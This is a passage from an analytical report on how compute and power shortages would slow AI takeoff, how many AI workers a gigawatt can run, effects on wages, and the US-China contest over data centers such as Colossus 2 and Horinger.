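Compute here means all the computing power a company uses for research and development, including experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The simulation cuts compute for all three in the same proportion.

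### Why new algorithms don't improve old training

Several takeoff models, including the original AI Futures Model and Epoch AI's GATE, multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency. This formula can't represent a sudden cut in compute well.

One option is to divide the accumulated compute by ten. Capability then immediately falls tenfold, as if the company had deleted its best model and had to retrain it on a smaller budget. This overestimates the slowdown, because the company can keep training its existing model and use it for research.

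The other option is to cut only new compute and leave the accumulated total unchanged. Every new algorithm then counts as improving the whole total, including training that the company finished years before the algorithm existed. Capability keeps growing at nearly the full rate of software progress, and the cut slows its growth by about half at most. This underestimates the slowdown, because a company benefits from a better training method only when it uses compute to train with it.

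The modified model instead values each unit of training compute at the software efficiency on the day the company spends it. Suppose a company's best model represents 10 units of effective compute, and the company has been adding 10 units a year. After a tenfold cut, it adds 1 unit a year at current efficiency. If software improves threefold over the next year, the company adds about 1.8 units and ends with 11.8. The usual formula with only new spending cut would give 33 units, because it would also triple the old 10. Dividing the accumulated compute by ten would leave the company with 1 unit on the day of the cut.

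### Deriving the slowdown

Let E be the effective compute behind the best model, T the training compute spent per year and S software efficiency. The company adds T × S to E each year, so its relative rate of progress is

rate of progress = T × S / E

A cut by a factor of k divides T by k, and progress immediately falls to 1/k of its old rate. It then partly recovers, because software (S) is still growing faster than E, so T × S / E rises until E grows as fast as S. From then on, the rate of progress equals the growth rate of software.

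That growth rate is again research effort divided by S^b, where b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If a now stands for the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute, cutting compute by a factor of k reduces research effort by a factor of k^a.

To find the lasting slowdown, N, compare the two companies when they have the same E. The company with less compute progresses N times more slowly, so its T × S must be N times smaller. Its T is k times smaller, which means its software must be k/N times better. But better software also makes the next improvement harder to find, by a factor of (k/N)^b. The total slowdown is the loss of research effort multiplied by this extra difficulty:

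N = k^a × (k/N)^b

Solving for N gives

N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))

If b is zero, ideas never get harder to find, and N equals k^a, which reflects only the loss of research effort. If b is extremely large, software hardly improves however much research a company does, and N approaches k, the full size of the cut.

For example, if a = 0.4 and b = 1, a tenfold compute cut reduces research effort by a factor of 10^0.4, or 2.5. The exponent in the formula is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7, and 10^0.7 is 5, so takeoff is five times slower. At any given level of capability, the company with less compute has software twice as efficient as the other company's. Finding the next improvement is therefore twice as hard, and 2.5 × 2 gives the same fivefold slowdown.

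The formula describes the period after progress has partly recovered. Just after the cut, progress is ten times slower.

With the inputs at their medians, the simulated cut slows progress by a factor of between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI is when the cut comes. In reply to a reader's question about timing, the author said that a cut two years before the Automated Coder would slow progress about fivefold. The derivation is less secure for a cut that early because it assumes that *a* stays the same across the whole tenfold range.

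A later cut probably slows research more because compute limits progress more tightly as AI takes over the labor. In the AI Futures Model, adding only coding labor can raise research effort at most 15-fold. With b at 1, raising a from 0.40 to 0.56 increases the slowdown from five to six.

### What a freeze does on its own

Separate runs of the AI Futures Model estimated the effect of a freeze. They used Kokotajlo's parameters, under which the Automated Coder arrives in 2030.

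| Growth of training and experiment compute | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 makes the wait for the Automated Coder about four times as long. Stopping it in 2029 delays the Automated Coder by only about a year, because the company has already installed most of the compute it needs, but takeoff still takes three times as long.

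A compute freeze slows progress gradually because it removes only future growth. In the model, a tenfold increase in experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. If experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, it raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year, while growth in human labor raises it by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without compute growth, software progress would average about half its normal pace over the first twelve years and eventually fall to about 30%. The freeze also stops growth in training compute, which roughly halves progress again, bringing the total to the fourfold slowdown.

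A compute cut reduces research effort immediately. If a company lost nine tenths of its compute at the start of 2029 and never regained any, takeoff might take five times as long, about 20 years instead of four. This estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying results from two versions of the model.

### How reliable the inputs are

The elasticity, a, comes from a poll of AI researchers. They can probably judge what they would do with somewhat more or less compute, but few have seen a leading company run on a tenth of its usual supply. If labor is a poor substitute for compute, the elasticity rises as compute gets scarcer, and a poll about small changes would underestimate the damage from a large cut. The poll could also overestimate the damage, if many of the experiments researchers had been running turned out to have little value.

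The difficulty parameter, b, is also uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts r, the return on software research, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, b is 1/r. The table applies the formula to a tenfold cut.

| Elasticity of research effort to compute (a) | r = 3.6 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.4 |
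|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 times slower | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last row corresponds to the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in which experiment compute is the only input to research. On that assumption, a tenfold compute cut slows a company tenfold, however hard ideas are to find.

Most of the uncertainty about the simulated slowdown comes from the current rate of software progress. For a given growth rate of research effort, faster software progress implies that ideas are becoming harder to find at a slower rate, which means a lower b and a milder slowdown. Estimates of the current rate of progress differ widely, so the wide interval for the slowdown is reasonable.

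A ceiling on software efficiency would matter less. Forethought estimates that software could become at least a million times more efficient after AI has fully automated AI research. The company with less compute needs software only about twice as efficient as the other company's to reach the same capability, so it would hit the ceiling only slightly sooner.

The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run. In practice, a company may have to train a new design from scratch. A run that takes 100 days on the full set of chips would take 1,000 days on a tenth of them, or 500 days with software twice as efficient. Both are longer than Epoch AI's estimate of about nine months for the longest sensible run. If takeoff requires several runs from scratch, the slowdown would be larger than in the model.

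Assuming proportional cuts biases the estimate in the other direction, because a company could protect its most useful work. It could also take compute away from customers, an option the model leaves out. Suppose research and development uses two thirds of a company's compute, and a power cut removes 90% of the total. If all the remaining compute goes to research and development, that work keeps 15% of its former compute instead of 10%. The slowdown would then be about fourfold, but the company would lose nearly all its revenue from selling access to its models.

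### From a compute cut to a power cut

If a government or an accident cut the electricity for AI by nine tenths, compute would gradually recover as owners replaced their chips with more efficient ones. If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, that alone would return compute to its original level in about seven years. A takeoff that would take one year with compute held constant at its full level would take six years with the sixfold slowdown, or about three and a half after allowing for better chips.

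If power comes back, compute recovers much faster. At the past growth rate of 3.1-fold a year, companies would make up a tenfold loss in about two years. New chips also soon made up for losses in a simulation of military strikes on AI infrastructure, so destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing AI compute had very little effect on when it reached superintelligence. Delays were much longer when the attacker also destroyed chip factories or kept destroying new data centers.

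The person who ran that simulation joined the discussion of the sixfold estimate after another reader asked how long a delay a cut would cause. In the simulation, removing 90% of the leading company's present and future compute, along with attacking the chip supply chain, delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it happened early. The delay shrank to six months as the attack moved closer to the date the company would have finished training.

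A sixfold slowdown adds five times the remaining time, as long as the cut lasts. The cut adds ten years if a company is two years from superintelligence with frozen compute, but only ten months if it is two months away. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger before cutting power would therefore gain much less time than one that acts early.

The sixfold figure doesn't apply to an ordinary power shortage, which can leave companies with less compute when takeoff begins but doesn't take away compute they already have. In the mild American case, AI has about 60% of the power that developers want at the end of 2030, and in the severe case about a quarter. If takeoff started then, with compute proportional to power and neither growing any further, it would be about 1.4 to 1.5 times slower in the mild case and 2.6 to 2.9 times slower in the severe one. The lower figure in each range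 uses the worked example's values of a and b, and the higher one is calibrated to the simulated sixfold slowdown.

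## How many AI workers the available power can run

A developer has to train a capable model only once, but every copy the developer runs needs chips and electricity. A power shortage could therefore delay the first AI system that can do most office work only slightly, but delay that system's effects on the economy by years.

In AI 2027, the AIs doing research need little power. Dean expects the leading company to end 2027 running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6% of its compute. That is about a million H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 0.55 GW at the efficiency he predicts, less than the largest existing sites already draw. His detailed table has 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens (words or parts of words) per second each, which is about half the total output his summary implies.

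Running each copy of a model faster reduces the total output of a given set of chips. Dean calculates that chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could run either 440,000 copies of a large model at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. The fast copies together would produce only about a fifteenth as much text. A research lab might accept that in exchange for speed, but an employer replacing office staff would usually prefer more workers.

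### AI workers per gigawatt

*Counting AGIs* estimates the size of an AI population by dividing the available compute by the compute each AI needs. The same division works for electricity:

workers = power × seconds in a day × utilization ÷ (energy per token × tokens per second × seconds worked per day)

Energy per token can be estimated from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At the end of 2025 the world had 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Epoch AI calculates that they could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. At an assumed 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw 8.5 gigawatts, or 0.43, 1.4 and 17 joules per output token respectively.

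Suppose an AI worker writes 35 tokens per second, about the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users accept. It would produce about a million tokens in an eight-hour day. Data centers run around the clock, so three such workers could share the same chips in shifts. But demand is uneven, so 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 50% utilization.

At 1.4 joules per token, a gigawatt produces about 61 trillion tokens a day. Half of that is enough for 30 million AI workers.

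This estimate is for Kimi K2.6, an open model that is cheaper to run than the best closed ones. Epoch AI's comparison of prices and likely profit margins implies that GPT-5.5 costs about four times as much to run. If it also uses four times as much energy, a gigawatt supports 7.6 million workers.

Nobody knows how many tokens a day's work takes, and *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* says the answer could decide whether energy becomes a serious bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. Both figures are for AI assisting people who still do their own jobs, so an AI that fully replaced a worker might need more.

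The table compares the results with the 135 million full-time workers that the United States had in 2024.

| Model and type of work | Joules per output token | Output tokens per workday | AI workers per GW | Power to match the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, short inputs | 0.43 | 1 million | 100 million | 1.3 GW |
| Open model, medium inputs | 1.4 | 1 million | 30 million | 4.4 GW |
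| Frontier model, medium inputs | 5.7 | 1 million | 7.6 million | 18 GW |
| Frontier model, medium inputs, heavy use | 5.7 | 5 million | 1.5 million | 89 GW |
| Frontier model, long inputs, heavy use | 68 | 5 million | 130,000 | About 1,060 GW |

The answers differ by a factor of about 800. In the first three rows, the power America already has for AI would be enough if all its chips were new. The last row would require more power than the country's entire peak demand.

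Tests of real hardware support the middle of the table. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many AI agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 system running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. The benchmark counts only the power the chips draw. If chips use 40% of a site's power, a one-gigawatt site could run about 25 million agents at once, or 37 million workers in shifts at half utilization. That is close to the 30 million in the second row.

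The older H200 ran only 2,600 agents per megawatt. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since NVIDIA set up the newer system and Artificial Analysis set up the older one. Still, old chips run far fewer workers per gigawatt than new ones.

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, starts from AI prices instead and estimates that an AI running on one H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. At 0.7 to 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, this gives about 3 to 4 million workers per gigawatt. Milkweed counts only tasks that current models can do, as does Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which arrives at about 7 million workers. None of these calculations shows that an AI can do a whole job. If an AI can do half of a job's tasks, the employer may still need the person.

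### Token demand and serving capacity

Epoch AI's May study found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. To estimate capacity, it calculated how long a rack of 72 chips takes to read a request and write the answer. It assumed that the slower of two processes, arithmetic and moving data from memory, determines the speed. After comparing the results with 111 real test runs, it lowered its estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

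By this method, capacity for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed has grown about tenfold a year, both at Google and across the industry. Epoch AI estimated current demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second, partly by supposing that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple do.

With medium inputs, capacity was 6 billion tokens per second. If both trends continued, demand at the top of the range would exceed capacity in under five months, and demand at the bottom would do so in about three years. With long inputs, demand of 4 billion tokens per second would already be eight times capacity. But much of the growth in tokens may come from small models that need little computing power, such as those that summarise search results. The capacity figure also covers only about 40% of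 the world's AI computing power, so a general shortage could be further off than these estimates suggest.

In November 2026, Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index of how well chips serve AI models. It found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold growth is more than the May study projected, but still well short of tenfold growth in demand.

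Chips already on order could run a very large AI workforce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. If the frontier-model agents work all shifts at half utilization, they are equivalent to about 50 to 260 million workers. These estimates are limited only by memory supply, and the chips would also need electricity.

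### How AI companies ration computing

Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. This is consistent with a shortage of computing capacity, which could be caused by a lack of electricity, chips or money. Uneven demand also helps explain why average utilization is well below 100%, since capacity that is scarce in the afternoon may sit idle at night.

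Companies can ration access less visibly through pricing. Major subscriptions have mostly kept their old prices, but companies have added expensive tiers, such as OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro alongside the $20 plan. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage the largest models will become more expensive and go mainly to valuable uses such as coding. Everyday users would switch to smaller models, which are improving so fast that these users might not lose any capability they have now.

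Developers can also put their own work first. In Dean's forecast, the share of the leading company's compute that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027. The company still serves many more customers, because its total compute grows 60-fold. If the electricity supply stopped growing, the same shift would leave customers with less than half the compute they had before, and research could continue while other users waited for access.

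### Two models of deployment

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to GCAM, a model of energy, the economy and the climate. Electricity use is computing multiplied by the energy per operation, so it falls only if efficiency improves faster than AI use grows. With no efficiency gains, American AI data centers would use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity.

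Varying how strongly users respond to the price of AI services changed electricity use by no more than 5%. But if a 1% rise in income increased AI use by 3.5% instead of 2.5%, AI would need about 150% more electricity by mid-century. The small effect of price suggests that a modest tax on AI's electricity would do little to limit deployment, whereas a physical limit on grid connections would limit it however much users were willing to pay.

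The model is less useful for the next few years. Its baseline electricity use only doubles between 2030 and 2050, about 3.5% growth a year, while token use has recently grown tenfold a year. It also has no local grid limits. And because it is a partial-equilibrium model, AI workers in it don't raise the incomes that drive demand for more of them.

Burtsev separates what software can achieve from what infrastructure can support. In his model, a developer may have the methods for AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level competence, before anyone has enough compute to deploy it. He measures the margin as

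headroom = compute available ÷ compute needed for AGI

at the moment when the software is ready. Going from AGI to far superhuman AI then takes another hundredfold increase in compute, while available compute grows about 28% a year. Burtsev chose all these numbers for illustration.

In this scenario, software makes that transition in about 12 years. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead throughout. With a headroom of 2, it falls behind and takes almost 16 years, so deployment comes about four years late. With a headroom of 0.75, infrastructure is already too small for AGI, so AGI also arrives more than a year late.

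Faster software makes the gap larger. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, which he doesn't combine with a power limit, software goes from AGI to far superhuman AI in about five months. Even with a headroom of 8 and compute growing 2.1-fold a year, as in the mild American power shortage, infrastructure would take more than three years to catch up. This assumes a shortage affects only deployment. If it also reduced the compute available for research, the software would arrive later and the gap would be smaller.

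### Effects on wages and growth

Scarce power raises the price of AI labor, because employers compete for a limited number of AI workers. Employers use them where an hour of work is worth most, and people keep the jobs where an AI would cost more than a person's wage. AI also adds less labor to the economy, which therefore grows more slowly than it would with ample power.

A simple calculation shows how large these effects could be. Suppose that a third of American AI power in 2030 runs AI workers, that each gigawatt supports 1.5 million of them (the frontier model with heavy use), and that each is as productive as an average full-time worker. Economists' standard production formula, with labor earning 60% of income and the stock of buildings and machines fixed, then gives these changes compared with having no AI workers:

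| American AI power at the end of 2030 | AI workers | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 GW (demand met) | 130 million | 50% higher | 24% lower |
| 155 GW (mild shortage) | 79 million | 32% higher | 17% lower |
| 65 GW (severe shortage) | 33 million | 14% higher | 8% lower |

The figures are for AI that can do any job, which no current system can do. Wages would recover as companies invested in more buildings and machines. If chips or software made AI workers five times as efficient, there would be enough power for 165 million of them even in the severe shortage, and for nearly 650 million if power demand were met. The shortage would then reduce output by more than it would without the efficiency gain, provided there was enough work for that many AI workers.

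The price of an AI worker determines how much a power shortage protects low-paid workers. At about $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, one of these AI workers costs about $2 an hour to run. Under Kim and colleagues' central assumption that a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 0.7%, the mild shortage doubles the price to about $4 and the severe one raises it sevenfold to about $14. In the mild case, an employer would gain by replacing anyone earning more than $4 an hour, which includes everyone paid at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25. In the severe case, the threshold would be about $14, so some low-paid jobs would be safe.

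These prices are very uncertain. If demand fell by only 0.2% for each 1% rise in price, the low end of Kim and colleagues' range, even the mild shortage would push the price to about $23 an hour. The extra money would go to whoever owned chips with the electricity to run them.

A sudden cut in power would be more disruptive once employers depended on AI workers. Halving the power could remove up to half of those workers at once, and people might no longer be trained to replace them.

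### Efficiency and the industrial explosion

Scarcity may not last, because developers keep finding ways to run AI with fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. NVIDIA claims that its next system, Vera Rubin, produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis, whose test NVIDIA used, has yet to review that result. The advantage may be quite different at other speeds.

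The number of AI workers could keep rising even if the power supply stopped growing. If each unit of compute served 1.8 times as many agents every year, and each year's new chips did 40% more computing per watt, the same electricity would run about 2.5 times as many agents as the year before. Demand might still grow faster, as it did while costs were falling 13-fold a year.

AI could also help build more power plants. In their 2025 Forethought essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that AI and robots could make physical production grow as dramatically as software. First, AI systems would direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could build copies of themselves in about a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

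If the second stage extended to electricity, it would overcome the shortage within a few years. The American grid may be adding about 20 GW of accredited capacity a year by 2030. If that annual addition doubled every year, the country would add 620 GW in five years, more than four fifths of its present peak demand. But only 60 GW of that would come in the first two years, and the new factories would need electricity too.

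Even a few gigawatts might run millions of AI engineers and planners, which could be enough to start an industrial explosion. This weakens the argument that scarce power would prevent one. Permits and land rights, which held up Project Jupiter, are a better reason to expect delay, because a state can refuse a right of way no matter how many engineers are available.

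## Colossus 2 and Horinger: which companies and countries can obtain and use gigawatts

Scarce electricity favors companies and countries that can bring power and chips together. SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, has both at the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of China's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap and plentiful. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's 1.1 million.

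The Horinger estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, because it relies on cooling equipment visible from space and on Huawei's chip sales. Epoch AI has also put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million, which would mean Horinger has only about 5% as much compute. By any of these estimates, Colossus 2 has at least seven times as much compute as Horinger.

### How Colossus 2 got its power

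Epoch AI's record of Colossus 2 begins in February 2025, when the site had no working chips. By October 2025 the site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and by April 2026 it had 560,000.

xAI moved this fast by installing gas turbines instead of waiting for a large grid connection. It had already done so in 2024 at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines there in aerial photographs, although xAI had no air permit for them. The county health department approved a permit for 15 that July, over the objections of residents and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run temporary units before it had an air permit. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite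 Imagery* compares images of the Memphis site with permits and company announcements, and warns against relying on such documents alone.

At the rate Holbrook and colleagues estimate, on-site power for all of Colossus 2's 946 megawatts of computing equipment would cost just under $5 billion, a small part of the total cost of such a site.

### Buying, renting or spreading out

A company that tried to copy Colossus 2 now might wait years for turbines. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports that delivery estimates have slipped to 2030 and that SpaceX is looking into making its own turbine blades. The company would also have to pay equipment deposits, secure a gas supply and an air permit, and raise about $38 billion per gigawatt of data center. A one-gigawatt site might no longer be large by the time it opened. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's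 Hyperion campus to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than three times what Colossus 2 has now.

Renting is much quicker. OpenAI went from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later by renting from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. xAI had been better than most at finding power, but a rival was willing to pay more to use it.

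Scarce power therefore doesn't shut out a developer that has plenty of revenue. It's harder on a startup, which has to pay the same rising rents. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused the increase. A developer that rents also depends on the company it rents from, and Anthropic rents in Memphis from a company that builds competing models.

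A company or country could also train one model across several smaller sites. Ten sites using the same chips as Colossus 2, with 95 megawatts of computing equipment each, would match Colossus 2's computing capacity, and each would need a much smaller grid connection. In the simplest arrangement, every site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange updates to keep their copies the same.

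For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the updates total 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them between sites over a link that carries one terabit per second takes at least 16 seconds. If the sites trained for 30 seconds between exchanges and waited for each one to finish, they would lose about a third of their time. Exchanging updates every ten minutes would cut the loss to under 3%, but the sites' copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, so the model might learn less from the same amount of computing.

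Introl's company blog post *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats an unverified claim that a Chinese network spanning 40 cities is 98% as efficient as a single site. Even if that is true for ordinary computing jobs, a frontier training run might not work as well. If it did, newcomers still might not gain much, because the largest developers can link their sites too, and Google has more than a dozen on Epoch AI's list.

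### How far scarcity would concentrate development

Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record for the largest AI data center at some point between August 2024 and mid-2026. The record has doubled every seven months, but this is weak evidence about how concentrated AI compute is, because the world's total has grown about as fast since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The largest site had roughly 1.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and 2.4% a year later.

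Ownership is far more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Electricity may have contributed to the increase, but these companies also have the most cash and the largest chip orders.

Much of this compute serves other customers or runs older products, such as the systems that choose advertisements. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and adding the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. To illustrate how long the leaders could expand by taking share from other users, Epoch AI imagines two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80%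 after five.

A power shortage would use up that room sooner. OpenAI forecasts that its capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Suppose it and Anthropic each have 12 GW at the end of that year, all in the United States. Together they would use about a third of American AI power if developers get all the power they want, about 40% in the mild shortage described earlier, and two thirds in the severe one.

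In a severe shortage, the leaders would probably miss their targets, since other companies have contracts and power plants of their own. But the leaders earn enough from each gigawatt to outbid most other users. The shortage would first affect smaller developers, universities and companies that run open models.

### Why cheap power hasn't made Horinger large

Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, 5.6 times the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives for Horinger. The American site also gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt, because its Nvidia chips are more efficient than Huawei's. Together these differences produce the fourteenfold gap in compute. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* likewise reports that a Chinese site would have only 40% of the compute of an American site with the same power.

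Huawei could make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity. At Horinger's present efficiency, matching Colossus 2 would take about 2.3 GW. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) quotes a local official who says data centers there pay about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 8 cents American industry pays. For a one-gigawatt site, the lower price would save about $260 million a year, which helps but is only 3% of the yearly cost of an American site, too little to determine where a company can build.

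Huawei has a much harder time supplying the chips. Each Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million of them. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 to all its customers. At Horinger's power use per chip, those would need about 1.4 GW, which China can easily supply. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

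Epoch AI identifies a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as what limits Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for China.

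ABC Color reports an estimate by Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, that Chinese computing centers use less than 30% of their AI chips' capacity on average. This is some evidence against a chip shortage, since owners should use scarce chips more fully. Bad software may be one reason they don't, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Local governments may also have built centers that few customers want. If Tencent is right, China could double its useful computing by raising average use to 60%, without any new chips.

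Epoch AI projects that Horinger's power will double by early 2028, but that its compute will rise by only about three quarters. A building due to open in December 2026 will use the same 910C chips as the existing buildings, but the next one, due in February 2028, will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. The projection implies that each of these performs like about half an H100. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reported that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had made most of the processors for the older 910 series. According to Heffernan, a Chinese factory now makes the processors for the 950, which may explain why the newer chip is weaker.

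Other Chinese sites may grow faster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another Inner Mongolian site with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly used by ByteDance. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now. But Trivium China (2026) calculated in May that all of Inner Mongolia had only about as much AI compute as Colossus 1. The region plans to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, and projects already running account for about 7% of that.

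### If America runs short and China does not

China does have advantages in construction. On the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, the energy company Envision built the first 120 megawatts in less than a year, at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, citing CNN, reports nearly 90 planned data centers in the city and none of the public opposition that American projects meet. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents such sites as proof of China's institutional advantages. It repeats Envision's claim that Galaxy has room for a million AI chips, which is more than all the Ascend 910Cs Huawei had sold by March.

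Heffernan argues that energy will therefore settle the contest between the two countries. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* is more cautious, and expects China to stay well behind in 2027 but thinks it has a serious chance of overtaking America after 2030. By then, America might face worse power shortages, and China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips.

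How fast China would have to grow depends on its starting point. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The table starts from that sevenfold gap at the end of 2025 and uses the American growth rates given earlier, with chip efficiency improving 40% a year.

| American AI power at the end of 2030 | Growth of American AI compute | Growth China needs to draw level by then |
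|---|---|---|
| 255 GW (demand met) | 2.3 times a year | 3.4 times a year |
| 155 GW (mild shortage) | 2.1 times a year | 3.1 times a year |
| 65 GW (severe shortage) | 1.8 times a year | 2.7 times a year |
| 20 GW (freeze since 2025) | 1.4 times a year | 2.1 times a year |

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead at about 16-fold. If that is right, China would have to grow about 17% faster in every row.

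Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity has nearly doubled each year since 2024, according to official figures in ABC Color. Even if all of China kept up that pace for five years, it would still trail the United States in every case except perhaps an American freeze. Huawei alone is unlikely to supply the chips for that growth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

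China also uses foreign chips, however, and an American power shortage could make more of them available. If American customers had nowhere to plug in new Nvidia chips, Nvidia would look for buyers elsewhere and have a stronger reason to lobby against export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China now has about 2 million H100-equivalents. An H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, so such a sale would more than double that stock. The chips would need roughly 3 GW, which China could supply without much trouble.

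Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the US government has tightened the rules on such rentals and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed new models as a result. Some data centers in the region now have powered chips sitting idle while Chinese developers are short of compute.

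For the next few years, chip supply and export rules matter more to China's position than American electricity does. That would change if China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers or the US government let Nvidia sell to China freely, because China's surplus power would then let it put new chips to work faster than America could.

### The Gulf states

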